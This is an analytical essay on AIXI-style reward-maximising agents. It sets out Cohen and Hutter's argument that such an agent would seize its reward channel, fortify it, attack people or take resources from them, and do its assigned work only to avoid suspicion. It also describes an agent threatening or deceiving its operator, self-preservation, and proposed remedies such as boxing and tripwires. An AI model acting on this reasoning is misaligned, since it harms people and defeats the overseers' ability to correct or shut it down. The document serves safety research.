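Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that Hutter's 2005 book discussed the possibility that AIXI, or any advanced AI that gets its reward from people, might manipulate or threaten them to get more. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain let loose in society, with rewards that come partly from its teachers. Hutter asks whether the robot would manipulate or threaten a teacher, but leaves the question unanswered. To the question of whether it would hack its own reward system, which Hutter compares to taking drugs, the paper's answer is "likely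 no", because the robot would die and so collect little reward in the long run. Hutter also cites Ring and Orseau, whose argument supports the opposite answer.

That answer relies heavily on the comparison with drugs. Taking heroin damages the body, but pressing a button harms a robot only if somebody retaliates, which gives the robot a reason to wait until it can press the button safely. Hutter later became much more pessimistic. In an article in The Decoder about their 2022 paper, Cohen and Hutter wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

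### The 2022 argument, premise by premise

The first of the argument's six premises is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen argues that many valuable tasks require this. For example, an agent given a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to guess early on what earns points and then test its guess.

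The interviewers at Hear This Idea asked Cohen about an objection from Alex Turner's essay "Reward is not the optimization target". Reward selects which behaviour survives training, so a trained agent need not want reward or even know that reward exists. Similarly, a breeder who always picks the best-behaved dog in a litter gets well-behaved dogs, even if the dogs know nothing about the breeder. Cohen replies that an agent which learns its goal from a score, and then pursues that goal, is maximising the score whatever one calls it. His reply doesn't quite settle the question for trained systems, since an agent can understand what would bring it reward without caring about reward. The question is much easier for AIXI, because its equation adds up only rewards and its list of programs includes every computable explanation of them.

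The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeking information when it is worth more than the reward given up to get it. AIXI does so by definition, but only as judged by its own prior. With a dogmatic prior, it might believe that touching the button leads to hell (minimal reward forever). Orseau showed that even with an ordinary prior, AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments, and this might be one of them. AIXI might therefore never discover what the button does. Cohen accepts that the premise can fail and has designed an agent for which it does.

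Next, the agent must not start with an overwhelming preference for the good-work explanation. Cohen gives the best counterexample, a program that has only ever seen chessboards. For that program, the explanation that winning brings reward is far shorter than the explanation that it is on Earth, where a computer simulates a chess game and gives reward when it records a win. If the difference were 1,000 bits, the test would be worthwhile only if the agent's horizon exceeded $1.5\times 2^{1000}$ steps. Cohen agrees that a chess program would ignore the longer explanation, and applies the argument to agents that have to understand the real world anyway. Such an agent already has a description of cameras, cables and computers, so it needs only a few more bits to pick out one of them as the source of reward.

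One of the interviewers suggested that designers could create the preference on purpose by covering the camera during training and telling the agent that these rewards do not count. But the agent has to receive that message through some channel, such as a second button. The hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees, unless the second button is down" then fits all the agent's observations, and it is only slightly longer than the original. Cohen thinks that enough additions like this might make the hypothesis too long for the agent to consider, and would like someone to test this. For AIXI, the choice of universal machine can make the gap between hypotheses arbitrarily large, but it cannot reduce the weight of the true environment to zero.

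The test must also risk little reward. If someone is watching and switches the agent off after a failed attempt, the agent loses all its remaining honest reward, $0.6n$ instead of 0.6. The number of steps then cancels out of the inequality, so planning over more steps no longer favors the attempt. The agent makes the attempt only if it already considers the signal explanation at least one and a half times as likely as the other. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that risks little, presumably one that nobody notices. That seems right for a robot with hands, but much less so for a program whose only actions are chess moves.

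The next premise is that the agent can take control of the channel. Cohen and colleagues assume that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve something unless a theoretical argument rules it out. But the lack of such an argument is weak evidence that the agent would succeed. Cohen grants that taking control would be hard, and thinks the agent would have to take over the world to keep it, since people would otherwise step in. One of the interviewers pointed out that large, well-organised groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. AIXI's definition doesn't settle whether control is possible, because AIXI picks the best of the actions available to it, and those might all be harmless.

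The last premise is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable one at a game if winning is possible. The main doubt is whether winning would be possible. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat a competent one, and people with a secure enough hold on the button might be similarly safe. They could also use other advanced agents to guard it. Cohen replies that the guards would have their own reward channels, and that the first agent could offer to secure those too, which the guards would have no reason to refuse. An agent whose reward depends on thwarting the first one would refuse, but Cohen calls that arrangement very unstable because the two have to cancel each other out every time, and a single slip by either gives the other a lasting advantage.

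The premises about hypotheses and planning hold for AIXI almost by definition, except when it fails to explore. The other premises depend on its environment and its universal machine. If all the premises hold, the agent gains control of its reward. The claim about human survival needs further argument, because an agent that controls its reward button might have no more interest in people.

### After the agent has the button

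One view is that the agent would just keep pressing the button. Every plan that includes pressing it brings the maximum reward of 1 per step, so none of these plans is better than another and the agent has no reason to do anything else. It might do some damage on the way to the button but would be harmless afterwards.

An agent that controls its reward button still has reason to prefer some plans to others, because some are more likely to keep the reward coming. The plans would be equal only if nothing could ever take the button away. When asked why an agent wouldn't be content to seal itself in and hold up pieces of paper, Cohen answered, "But what if a comet comes?" An agent that could raise its chance of keeping maximal reward from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$ would do so.

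Suppose the agent holds the button but has a 1 per cent chance per step of losing it for ever, before it collects that step's reward. It can carry on pressing, or it can first spend 20 steps on fortifications. It gets no reward during those 20 steps and runs the same 1 per cent risk, but afterwards the risk is only 0.1 per cent per step. Over $n$ steps, the two plans are worth

$$\text{pressing: } 99\,(1-0.99^{n}) \qquad \text{fortifying: } 0.99^{20}\times 999\,(1-0.999^{\,n-20})$$

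| Steps | Keep pressing | Fortify first |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26 | 8 |
| 99 | 62.4 | 62.1 |
| 100 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 511 |

With 30 steps left, the agent would spend two thirds of its remaining time building walls that it could use only briefly. With 1,000 steps left, fortifying brings more than five times as much reward as not fortifying. Fortifying becomes the better choice at a horizon of 100 steps.

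The agent must see some risk for fortifying to be worthwhile, but the risk can be small. Over 1,000 steps, if fortifying always divides the risk by ten, it is worthwhile at a risk of 1 in 20,000 per step, but not at 1 in 30,000. An agent that saw no risk would lose 20 units of reward by fortifying, so it would not do it.

The decision also depends on how much reward the agent gives up while building. At the original 1 per cent risk and a horizon of 1,000 steps, it would accept up to 172 unrewarded steps of building. If it can build and press at the same time, it loses no reward, so any reduction in risk is worth having, however small. People tend to feel that using up energy is bad in itself, but AIXI's equation contains nothing like that feeling, and Cohen points out that it is unclear how to give it to an agent.

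Finally, the agent must be able to represent the loss. AIXI can easily represent the loss of a button with an environment program that outputs a reward of 0 from some step onwards. It cannot so easily represent the destruction of the computer that runs it, because its equation is based on the assumption that there will be another action to choose.

The agent could do all this without being hostile to people, who matter to it as one source of risk among others. Orseau told Muehlhauser that once nobody can threaten the agent or force it to do anything, it will regard people only as tools. It could bribe them, hide from them or move far away, and it would attack only if that looked better than the alternatives.

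An attack could also fail. Suppose the fortified agent still faces a 0.1 per cent risk per step of losing the button, nearly all of it from people. An attack would either cut this risk to 0.01 per cent or lose the button immediately. With 1,000 steps to go, the agent expects about 952 units of reward if an attack succeeds and about 632 if it leaves people alone, so it would attack if it put the chance of failure below 34 per cent. With 30 steps to go, it would attack only if that chance was below 1.4 per cent.

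Cohen's case for a catastrophe rests more on competition for resources than on fighting. The agent can always use more energy to make its reward slightly safer, while people need some of that energy to grow food. The gains eventually become tiny. With a million steps at stake, going from a $1-10^{-6}$ chance of keeping its reward to a $1-10^{-7}$ chance is worth at most 0.9 of one step's reward. But the agent still has a reason to do it if the effort takes away nothing it values.

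However, when the interviewers asked why the agent would not rewrite its own code, Cohen answered partly that an agent already almost certain of maximal reward has little reason to try things nobody has done before, in case they go wrong. The same caution would count against unprecedented engineering projects on the scale of a planet. It's hard to say whether it would outweigh the added protection from such projects without knowing how risky they look to the agent. For an agent with a very long horizon, moderate fortification seems close to certain under these premises, but using every available resource seems considerably less certain.

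Recent work mostly supports the more pessimistic view. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that reward tampering alone may not be enough for the agent, because its operators might notice. It might also seek control over much of society and the economy to secure its electricity and spare parts. Because it could gain far more reward after a takeover than before, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion. Cohen likewise expects an agent that cannot yet take control to avoid anything that looks bad, since people would switch it off. If this is right, good behaviour from such an agent is weak evidence about what it would do with more power. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also accepts that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose.

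### Changing what counts as success

The most direct remedy is to stop defining the agent's goal as a reward signal. Hibbard's model-based utility (2012) calculates utility from the agent's model of the world, so the agent gains nothing by holding down the reward button with a book.

An agent can also change people, since they are part of the world. In 2001 Hibbard proposed that an AI learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and use it to reinforce its own behaviour. Hibbard later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, and illustrated the problem with an agent that operates on a person's brain so that it is rewarded whether or not it helps. The later design judges the future by human values fixed at one point in the history, so altering people afterwards doesn't raise the score unless their earlier selves would have approved.

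An agent that scores the state of the world instead of its reward signal still has reason to guard things. If it wants a wall to stand for a thousand years, it has as much interest in fortifications as an agent that wants a button to stay pressed. Cohen accepts that even an agent convinced that its reward depends only on the magic box might seek power to make sure that everything went well. This would be a much better outcome, since by assumption the box measures what is good. With a cruder measure, the outcome might be no better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* develops mathematical tools for extending AIXI to a wide class of utility functions. These tools make such agents easier to define, but people still have to choose the utility function.

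Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should learn the function. It begins with a pool of candidate utility functions, and after a history $h$ it scores the outcome by its average over them:

$$\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

A press of the button is now evidence about which $U$ is right. If the person presses it after a fluent translation, functions that assign fluency high utility gain weight. If the agent presses the button itself, it learns nothing about what people value, because it knows the press was its own. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues similarly, comparing reward with perception. An image on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, and someone who recognises an optical illusion can discount it. A manufactured reward is misleading evidence in the same way, so an agent that knows where the reward came from has no reason to want it.

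I find the weak point in the rule $P(U\mid h)$, which the designers have to supply.

 

The comparison with an optical illusion assumes that the agent already treats reward as evidence of something other than the reward. Cohen and colleagues say it cannot learn this from observation alone. If the pool includes a function that values pressed buttons, and the rule counts every press as evidence for that function, the agent still has a reason to press the button itself.

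Everitt and Hutter's *value reinforcement learning*, from 2016, adds a check on the agent's actions. The agent again treats reward as evidence about the right utility function, but before it acts it compares two forecasts of the next reward, one from its model of the environment and one from its beliefs about utility. It may take the action only if the forecasts agree. For the book on the button, the environment model forecasts a reward of 1, but the beliefs about utility forecast 0 because a page of nonsense is worth nothing, so the check blocks the action. Nobody has to list in advance which actions count as tampering, but the check depends on the agent's beliefs being accurate. If the agent thought that people valued pressed buttons, both forecasts would be 1 and the check would allow the action.

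Cohen's pessimistic agent keeps ordinary rewards but handles uncertainty differently. It judges each plan by its worst result under any reasonably plausible model. Honest translation earns about 0.6 under both explanations of the reward. The book earns 1 if the reward follows the signal but 0 if the reward follows good work, so the agent goes on translating because its worst case is better. The drawback is that the agent also avoids harmless new plans, because at least one plausible model usually predicts that a new plan will go badly.

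### Confining the agent to short episodes

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter keep the reward unchanged but shorten the period over which the agent tries to maximize it. Their agent, BoMAI (for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

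BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode is over, when that episode's rewards are already fixed. Power outside the room is therefore useless to it, just as fortifying would be useless to an agent that could begin building only after its last step. BoMAI can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because limiting how far ahead it counts reward does not limit how much of the past it learns from.

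A human mentor does the exploring, taking over from BoMAI for whole episodes. The mentor is more likely to take over when BoMAI expects to learn more from it, and the probability of a takeover falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, but the theorem does not prove this.

The same two explanations of reward are possible for BoMAI. Its reward might be the number that the operator enters or the number that ends up in a certain memory cell, and both hypotheses fit the data as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If it is the number in the memory cell, BoMAI could try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts some process that changes the cell.

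Cohen and colleagues deal with this by changing the prior. Each environment program gets a limited workspace of $\ell$ cells during an episode and an unlimited one between episodes, and its weight includes a factor of $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. A program that makes reward depend only on the room can wait until the episode ends to model the outside world, but one that makes reward depend on what the operator does later has to work out those outside events before it prints the reward, which should take more cells. If it takes ten more, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024 when $\beta$ is 1/2, and by a factor of ten billion when $\beta$ is 1/10. They prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1.

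The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more space than the true one. As evidence, the paper reports that among better-than-median programs on the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible but is far from proving it, because a single compact harmful model would make it false. The theorem also doesn't specify how small $\beta$ must be.

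The guarantee applies only in the long run. For the earlier period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans for it. BoMAI could still seek power inside the room. It has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a fault that people can fix by trial and error, because it doesn't endanger anyone outside.

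Blackmail is a more serious worry. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the damage off. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works if BoMAI demands a particular act, but less well if the operator can't tell which ordinary act would do the harm, because the operator has to do something eventually.

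The end of the episode also has to be a physical event. Cohen gives the example of an agent that counts reward for one hour but could break the clock in an hour and a half, if breaking it meant that the hour never officially ended. Safety then depends on how long the agent would need to break the clock, which may be much less than it would need to take over the world.

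## How AIXI represents its own death

AIXI's equation has no term for death, so describing how AIXI treats death requires a definition. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines an agent as dead from the first step at which its environment fails to produce a percept. A policy gives an action for every history that ends in a percept, so if the next percept never comes, the agent takes no further action.

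An environment can fail in this way because AIXI's candidate environments are semimeasures, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than 1. Let $h$ be the history and $a$ the action that the agent has just taken. The *semimeasure loss* of an environment $\nu$ is the missing part,

$$L_\nu(ha) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

and Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent dies at that step. In the earlier example with the data 0101, a program that had stopped printing had 2/11 of the remaining weight. If those bits were an agent's percepts, the agent would put its chance of dying at the next step at 2/11, or about 18 per cent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* treats the shortfall in the same way, as the probability that the sequence stops there.

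The definition can represent any pattern of risk, because the loss can depend on the whole history and the latest action. For example, a semimeasure can describe a bridge that is safe for the first hundred crossings and then has a 5 per cent chance of killing the agent on each later crossing.

### Why death is worth 0

Another way to model death is as a trap in the environment, a state in which the agent receives the same percept forever whatever it does. This model requires choosing the reward in that percept. Martin and colleagues prove that if the reward is 0, the trap and the missing percept are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected reward.

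The proof starts from an environment $\mu$ whose probabilities can add up to less than 1 and builds a second environment, $\mu'$, with one extra percept, "dead", which has a reward of 0. $\mu'$ gives "dead" whatever probability $\mu$ leaves unassigned and keeps the probabilities of all other percepts the same, so its probabilities always add up to 1. Once "dead" has appeared, $\mu'$ repeats it for ever.

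The value of a policy is the sum of the rewards it might receive, each multiplied by the probability of receiving it. $\mu$ and $\mu'$ give the same terms for histories in which "dead" never appears. The sum for $\mu'$ also has terms for the steps after death, but these add nothing because each reward is 0. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, so the same policy is best in both.

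So an agent of this kind values its future after death at 0, although nobody chose that number and the agent's definition doesn't state it. The agent can act on this value without a concept of death.

### What happens when every reward goes down by 1

Death's fixed value of 0 matters because designers can choose the other rewards freely. Suppose AIμ, which knows the true risk of death, has ten steps left with a reward of 0.4 at each, but could instead take an action that ends its percepts at once. Living is worth 4 and dying is worth 0, so it chooses to live.

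Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the reward per step to −0.6 and the value of living to −6. Dying is still worth 0, so AIμ takes the fatal action.

Martin and colleagues prove a general version of each case. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above 0, AIμ never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative and such a lethal action is available, AIμ always takes one. If rewards can have either sign, its choice depends on whether it expects its future rewards to add up to more than 0. In the example, life is worth 1 after subtracting 0.3 from each reward, and −5 + 4 = −1 after subtracting 0.5.

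This change would make no difference in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, as long as the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Every policy then receives a reward at every step, so subtracting 1 from each reward over ten steps lowers every policy's total by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

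With a semimeasure, a policy loses 1 only for each step it survives. If $N$ is the number of rewards it collects before it dies or reaches the horizon, adding a constant $d$ to every reward changes its value by

$$d\times \text{(expected value of } N)$$

For the policy of dying at once, $N$ is 0 and nothing changes. For the policy of living, $N$ is 10. A negative $d$ therefore penalises long lives, and a positive one favours them. (Multiplying the rewards by a positive number is still harmless, because it leaves 0 where it was.)

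A designer could remove the effect by adding the "dead" percept explicitly and lowering its reward along with the others. Dying at once would then give a reward of −1 at each of the ten steps, for a total of −10. Living would give −6, so AIμ would prefer to live.

Martin and colleagues suggest using this effect as a tripwire. Researchers worry that an advanced agent would resist being switched off, because it could then collect no more reward. An agent with negative rewards would instead have a motive to destroy itself, and would do so as soon as it was able, before it could become dangerous. Other proposed tripwires rely on a rule the agent must not break, which a clever agent might find a way around, but this one needs no rule because the agent has a motive to trigger it.

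The proposal is tentative, and its proponents concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. The theorem assumes that the agent already has a fatal action available. An agent that had to work for its own destruction might do a lot of damage in the process, for instance by provoking people to attack it. Its designers would have to give it an easy and harmless way to die, which Martin and colleagues call a significant design challenge.

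### Whether death cancels earlier rewards

The *recursive value function*, which Martin and colleagues use, includes the rewards that an agent collects before it dies. Hutter's original definition, the *iterative value function*, excludes them if the agent dies before the horizon.

The AIXI equation given earlier works in the second way. Its last sum covers only the programs that output a full sequence of percepts up to step $m$. A program that outputs a reward of 1 and then stops before step $m$ is left out of the sum, so that reward adds nothing to the value the agent calculates.

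Leike and Hutter give an example in which an agent with the iterative value function and an infinite horizon chooses the much smaller of two total rewards. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other, which the agent takes, gives a reward of, say, 0.001, after which the environment continues for ever with rewards of 0.

A less extreme case has two jobs, each ten steps long. The safe job pays 0.4 per step. The risky job pays 0.9 per step, but before each payment there is a 10 per cent chance that the worker dies. The recursive value of the risky job is

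$$0.9\times(0.9+0.9^2+\cdots+0.9^{10}) \approx 5.28$$

which is more than the 4 that the safe job brings. Its iterative value is the full pay of 9 multiplied by the 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten steps, or about 3.14, so the iterative agent takes the safe job. The recursive agent avoids certain death, as the theorem requires, but will risk its life if the pay is high enough.

When rewards are negative, the iterative agent also has less reason than the recursive agent to die quickly. At −0.6 per step, an agent that lives for nine steps and dies on the tenth has a recursive value of −5.4. Its iterative value is 0, the same as for dying at once, because death cancels all the rewards before it.

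The two functions agree whenever the environment's probabilities add up to 1. Leike and Hutter use the name AIμ only in that case, so for them the difference affects only AIXI and similar agents. Martin and colleagues also use the name for an agent that knows its environment has a real chance of ending. The recursive function seems the better choice for both AIXI and this kind of AIμ, since it counts the rewards an agent receives before the environment ends.

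### Why survival makes AIXI discount danger

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death from experience, but it never experiences a death. Martin and colleagues compare two hypotheses: the true, risky environment and its safe twin, which is the same environment with its percept probabilities rescaled at each step to add up to 1. If the risky environment gives one percept a probability of 60 per cent and another 30 per cent, with a 10 per cent chance of death, the twin gives them 66.7 and 33.3 per cent.

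Whichever of the two percepts arrives, the risky hypothesis gave it only 0.9 times the probability that the twin did. Each step survived therefore multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis against the twin by 0.9. If the two start out equal, the odds after $n$ steps are $0.9^n$:

| Steps survived | Odds of the risky hypothesis against its twin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

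Only a death could raise the odds of the risky environment against its twin, and a dead agent cannot update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise on any history, and that they fall each time the agent survives a step that carried a real risk. AIXI therefore grows more confident that it is safe as it survives more danger. Higher starting odds for the risky environment, which is the true one, only delay this. If its program is 10 bits shorter than the twin's, the odds start at 1,024 to 1 and fall below 1 to 1 after 66 steps.

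This reasoning is sound given the prior. If 1,000 agents start in the risky environment and 1,000 in the safe one, about five of the first group and all of the second will be alive after 50 steps. A survivor that doesn't know which group it belongs to is right to think it is almost certainly in the safe one, although the five survivors in the risky environment will be mistaken.

The belief can still lead an agent to take a deadly risk. Suppose an agent has to choose one route for its next 20 journeys. A mountain road is safe and gives a reward of 0.8 per journey. A frozen lake gives 1, but each crossing has a true 10 per cent chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. AIμ, which knows the true risk, expects a total of 16 from the road and 7.9 from the lake, so it takes the road. An agent that gives equal weight to the true risk and to a perfectly safe lake expects about 14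 from the lake, so it also takes the road. But if it has already had to cross the lake seven times and survived, its odds for the true risk against the safe lake have fallen from 1 to 0.48. It now expects slightly more than 16 from the lake, so it takes the lake.

Martin and colleagues also prove a long-run result specifically for AIXI with its universal prior. Along the sequence of actions the agent actually takes, its estimated chance of dying at the next step goes to 0, whether the true environment is safe or risky. This result is less important than the one about the odds after a finite number of steps. With a constant risk of 10 per cent per step, the agent is practically certain to die eventually, so it never reaches the limit. It has a real chance of living for ever only if the risks shrink fast enough, and in that case AIμ would also expect the risk to vanish.

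AIXI's growing confidence in its survival covers only risks it has taken. Suppose that rewards are positive, one action is always safe, and another is jumping off a cliff. If AIXI assigns a high enough probability to the jump being fatal, it never jumps. The risky hypothesis and its twin then predict the same percepts at every step, so their relative odds never change. AIXI may become certain that it will survive and still believe that a jump would kill it.

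AIXI could be wrong about which actions are fatal. If it believes that a harmless action is fatal, it may never try it, just as an AIXI with a dogmatic prior never tests whether the hell it expects is real. It could also mistake a fatal action for a harmless one, and trying that action once would end its percepts without correcting the error.

The theorem that AIμ seeks certain death when rewards are negative doesn't carry over directly to AIXI, because AIXI is never certain of dying. Whatever it does, some program that fits its history will produce another percept. With negative rewards, AIXI would still tend to choose actions with a high estimated chance of death, but each time it survived, that estimate would fall and it would be less inclined to try again. If it gave equal weight to "jumping kills nine times out of ten" and "jumping is harmless", it would put its chance of dying at 45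 per cent for a first jump and, if it survived, 8 per cent for a second.

### Missing probability as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability should represent death. In the 0101 example, that probability belongs to a program that stops making predictions after four bits. One can interpret the program literally, as a world that ends at that point, or as an incomplete model of a world that continues.

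On the second reading, the agent doesn't know how to divide the missing 2/11 between the possible next bits. The probability of a 0 could be anything from 8/11 to 10/11, and the probability of a 1 from 1/11 to 3/11. The agent's belief is then a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes credal sets as a simple way to represent uncertainty that no single distribution can capture.

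An agent with such a belief needs a rule for making decisions. Wyeth and Hutter investigate the *Choquet integral*, a kind of average that works even when probabilities don't add up. Suppose a bet pays 10 if the next bit is a 0 and 2 if it is a 1. The agent is sure of getting at least 2. It has a guaranteed probability of 8/11 of getting the other 8 as well. The Choquet integral adds these up:

$$2 + 8\times\tfrac{8}{11} \approx 7.82$$

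This equals the ordinary average if all the missing probability goes to the worse result, since $(8\times 10 + 3\times 2)/11$ is also about 7.82. The Choquet integral is therefore a worst-case average over the credal set, and an agent that uses it picks the policy with the best worst case. If the missing 2/11 meant death, with a payment of 0, the bet would be worth only 7.45.

The worst case for an agent is that once its predictions stop, every reward is the lowest possible. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same total as dying. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of total discounted reward equals the recursive value function whenever rewards come from a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. Under the usual convention that rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that treats the end of its predictions as death can therefore behave identically to one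 that treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst.

The agreement fails when the lowest possible reward is not 0. The table lists the two jobs again, with a third option of ending the agent's percepts immediately. The lowest possible reward is 0 in the first three rows and −1 in the last three, where every reward is 1 lower.

| Plan | Death, recursive value | Death, iterative value | Ignorance, worst case |
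|---|---|---|---|
| Safe job | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risky job | 5.28 | 3.14 | 5.28 |
| End at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe job, rewards lowered by 1 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Risky job, rewards lowered by 1 | −0.59 | −0.35 | −4.72 |
| End at once, rewards lowered by 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Under both versions of the death reading, the agent switches to ending at once when the rewards are lowered. Under the ignorance reading it does not, because the missing future counts as ten rewards of −1, so every plan loses 10. The suicidal behaviour that Martin and colleagues found, and the tripwire they would build on it, therefore depend on reading the missing probability as death.

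Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which all rewards are positive. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time it is chosen there is a 1/2 chance that the percepts end before the reward arrives. The first step has weight 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. If the end of the percepts is treated as death, with no further reward, always choosing the first action is worth 1 and always choosing the second is worth 2/3. If it is treated as ignorance about what follows, the agent assumes the worst case for the missing steps, which is a reward of 1 each because no reward can be lower. Always choosing the second action is then worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

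The death reading can also express preferences that the ignorance reading cannot. In Wyeth and Hutter's extension of AIXI, a designer who treats the end of a history as death can assign any utility to a history that ends. For example, the designer could define an agent that prefers to die as soon as it has finished building a wall. The Choquet integral, used under the ignorance reading, cannot express this preference because it scores every ended history by its worst possible continuation.

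The ignorance reading makes values easier to approximate. With suitable utility functions, the Choquet value is lower semicomputable, which means a program can approach it with estimates that only rise. They only rise because the agent assumes the worst about everything it has not yet computed, so each further prediction can only improve the estimate. If endings instead count as 0 and rewards can be negative, a newly found continuation can lower the estimate. The practical gain is small, since Leike and Hutter's nearly optimal version of AIXI needs only limit computability.

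Neither reading has a decisive argument for it. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a forum post about the paper, Wyeth writes that the death interpretation has not been sufficiently justified. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance alone gives no reason to expect the worst. Another option is to rescale the remaining probabilities, but this would value the risky job at its full pay of 9, as if the risk did not exist. Rescaling is sensible if the missing probability comes from a model that has broken down, but reckless if it comes from a danger.

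### Which events end the percepts

All these results take the location of the missing probability as given. AIμ avoids a fatal action because its designers have given it an environment $\mu$ in which that action produces no percept. The theorem covers what AIμ does with this knowledge, but not how an agent could get it.

AIXI has to estimate its chance of death from a list of programs, and programs stop for many reasons. One may stop after exactly a million steps because a million is easy to specify, even if the agent is in no danger then. Another may continue after the agent's computer has been crushed, printing black camera images and a reward of 0 forever. In that program, the agent is dead in the ordinary sense but not in the sense that Martin and colleagues define. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the semimeasure loss tends to coincide with a real chance of death.

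Experience gives AIXI little help in choosing between such programs. AIXI has only seen histories in which its percepts continued, so a program that ends when the computer is destroyed and one that doesn't have made the same predictions so far, as long as they agree about everything else. Their relative weight depends on their lengths, and so partly on the universal machine. The result that AIXI increasingly believes it is safe concerns the size of its estimated risk along its own path, and doesn't connect that risk with any physical object. Whether AIXI could learn that dropping an anvil on its computer would end its percepts is a separate question, which researchers call the anvil problem.

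## Whether AIXI would protect the machine that runs it

The anvil problem is whether a robot whose computer runs a close approximation of AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head. Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI would eventually do so to find out what happened. No computer can run AIXI itself, so the problem can only concern approximations, but a close approximation would share AIXI's assumptions about its own place in the world.

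### The Cartesian boundary

*Embedded Agency* (2019) introduces these assumptions with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can directly alter his brain. AIXI is separated from its environment in the same way. Researchers call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances.

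Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the separation between AIXI and its environment more exactly. AIXI's actions adapt to its percepts, but its policy is fixed, and no event in the environment can overwrite it. A real robot is an embedded agent, so heat can corrupt its memory and a person with access to its hardware can change its policy.

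### The anvil argument, premise by premise

AIXI's list of hypotheses contains only environments that a program can at least approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's own behaviour in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that a world containing AIXI is therefore not on the list. So AIXI has no hypothesis in which a machine in the world produces its choices, or in which an anvil could stop it from choosing well. AIXItl is computable, but it needs far more computing time than any program on its own list.

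These premises don't fully support the conclusion. No computable agent can simulate itself in full detail, and neither can people, yet people still learn that a blow to the head hurts. AIXI's list also includes programs that model the robot's computer approximately and treat whatever they cannot compute as random.

The obstacle is that AIXI's equation assumes the best available action at every future step. A program can simulate the anvil smashing the computer, but the equation will still feed that program the best available action at every later step.

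AIXI can therefore represent the loss of its camera, its arms or its reward, and even an end to its percepts, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. However, it cannot represent a future in which it still receives percepts but chooses badly because of damage.

This is a good reason to think that AIXI may not learn to protect its computer. The prediction that it will destroy the computer is a stronger claim, because AIXI would need to expect some gain from doing so. Let $r$ be the average reward it gets now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $g$ be the probability it gives to the idea that smashing the computer leads to a reward of 1 for ever, and $\ell$ the probability that it leads to 0 for ever. Otherwise, nothing changes. Smashing the computer is then worthwhile only if

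$$g\,(1-r) > \ell\,r$$

At an average reward of 0.5, AIXI has to consider the gain more likely than the loss, and at 0.9, more than nine times as likely. AIXI's definition does not fix $g$ and $\ell$, which depend on its universal machine and its history. Orseau's result about exploration also counts against the prediction, since AIXI can permanently stop experimenting when it expects experiments to lose too much reward.

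AIXI might even protect the computer for the wrong reason. Its programs could come to describe the box in the robot's chest as a device that helps increase AIXI's reward, which would make the box worth keeping intact. Nobody has proved either that AIXI would reason this way or that it would drop the anvil.

### Four ways to interfere with it

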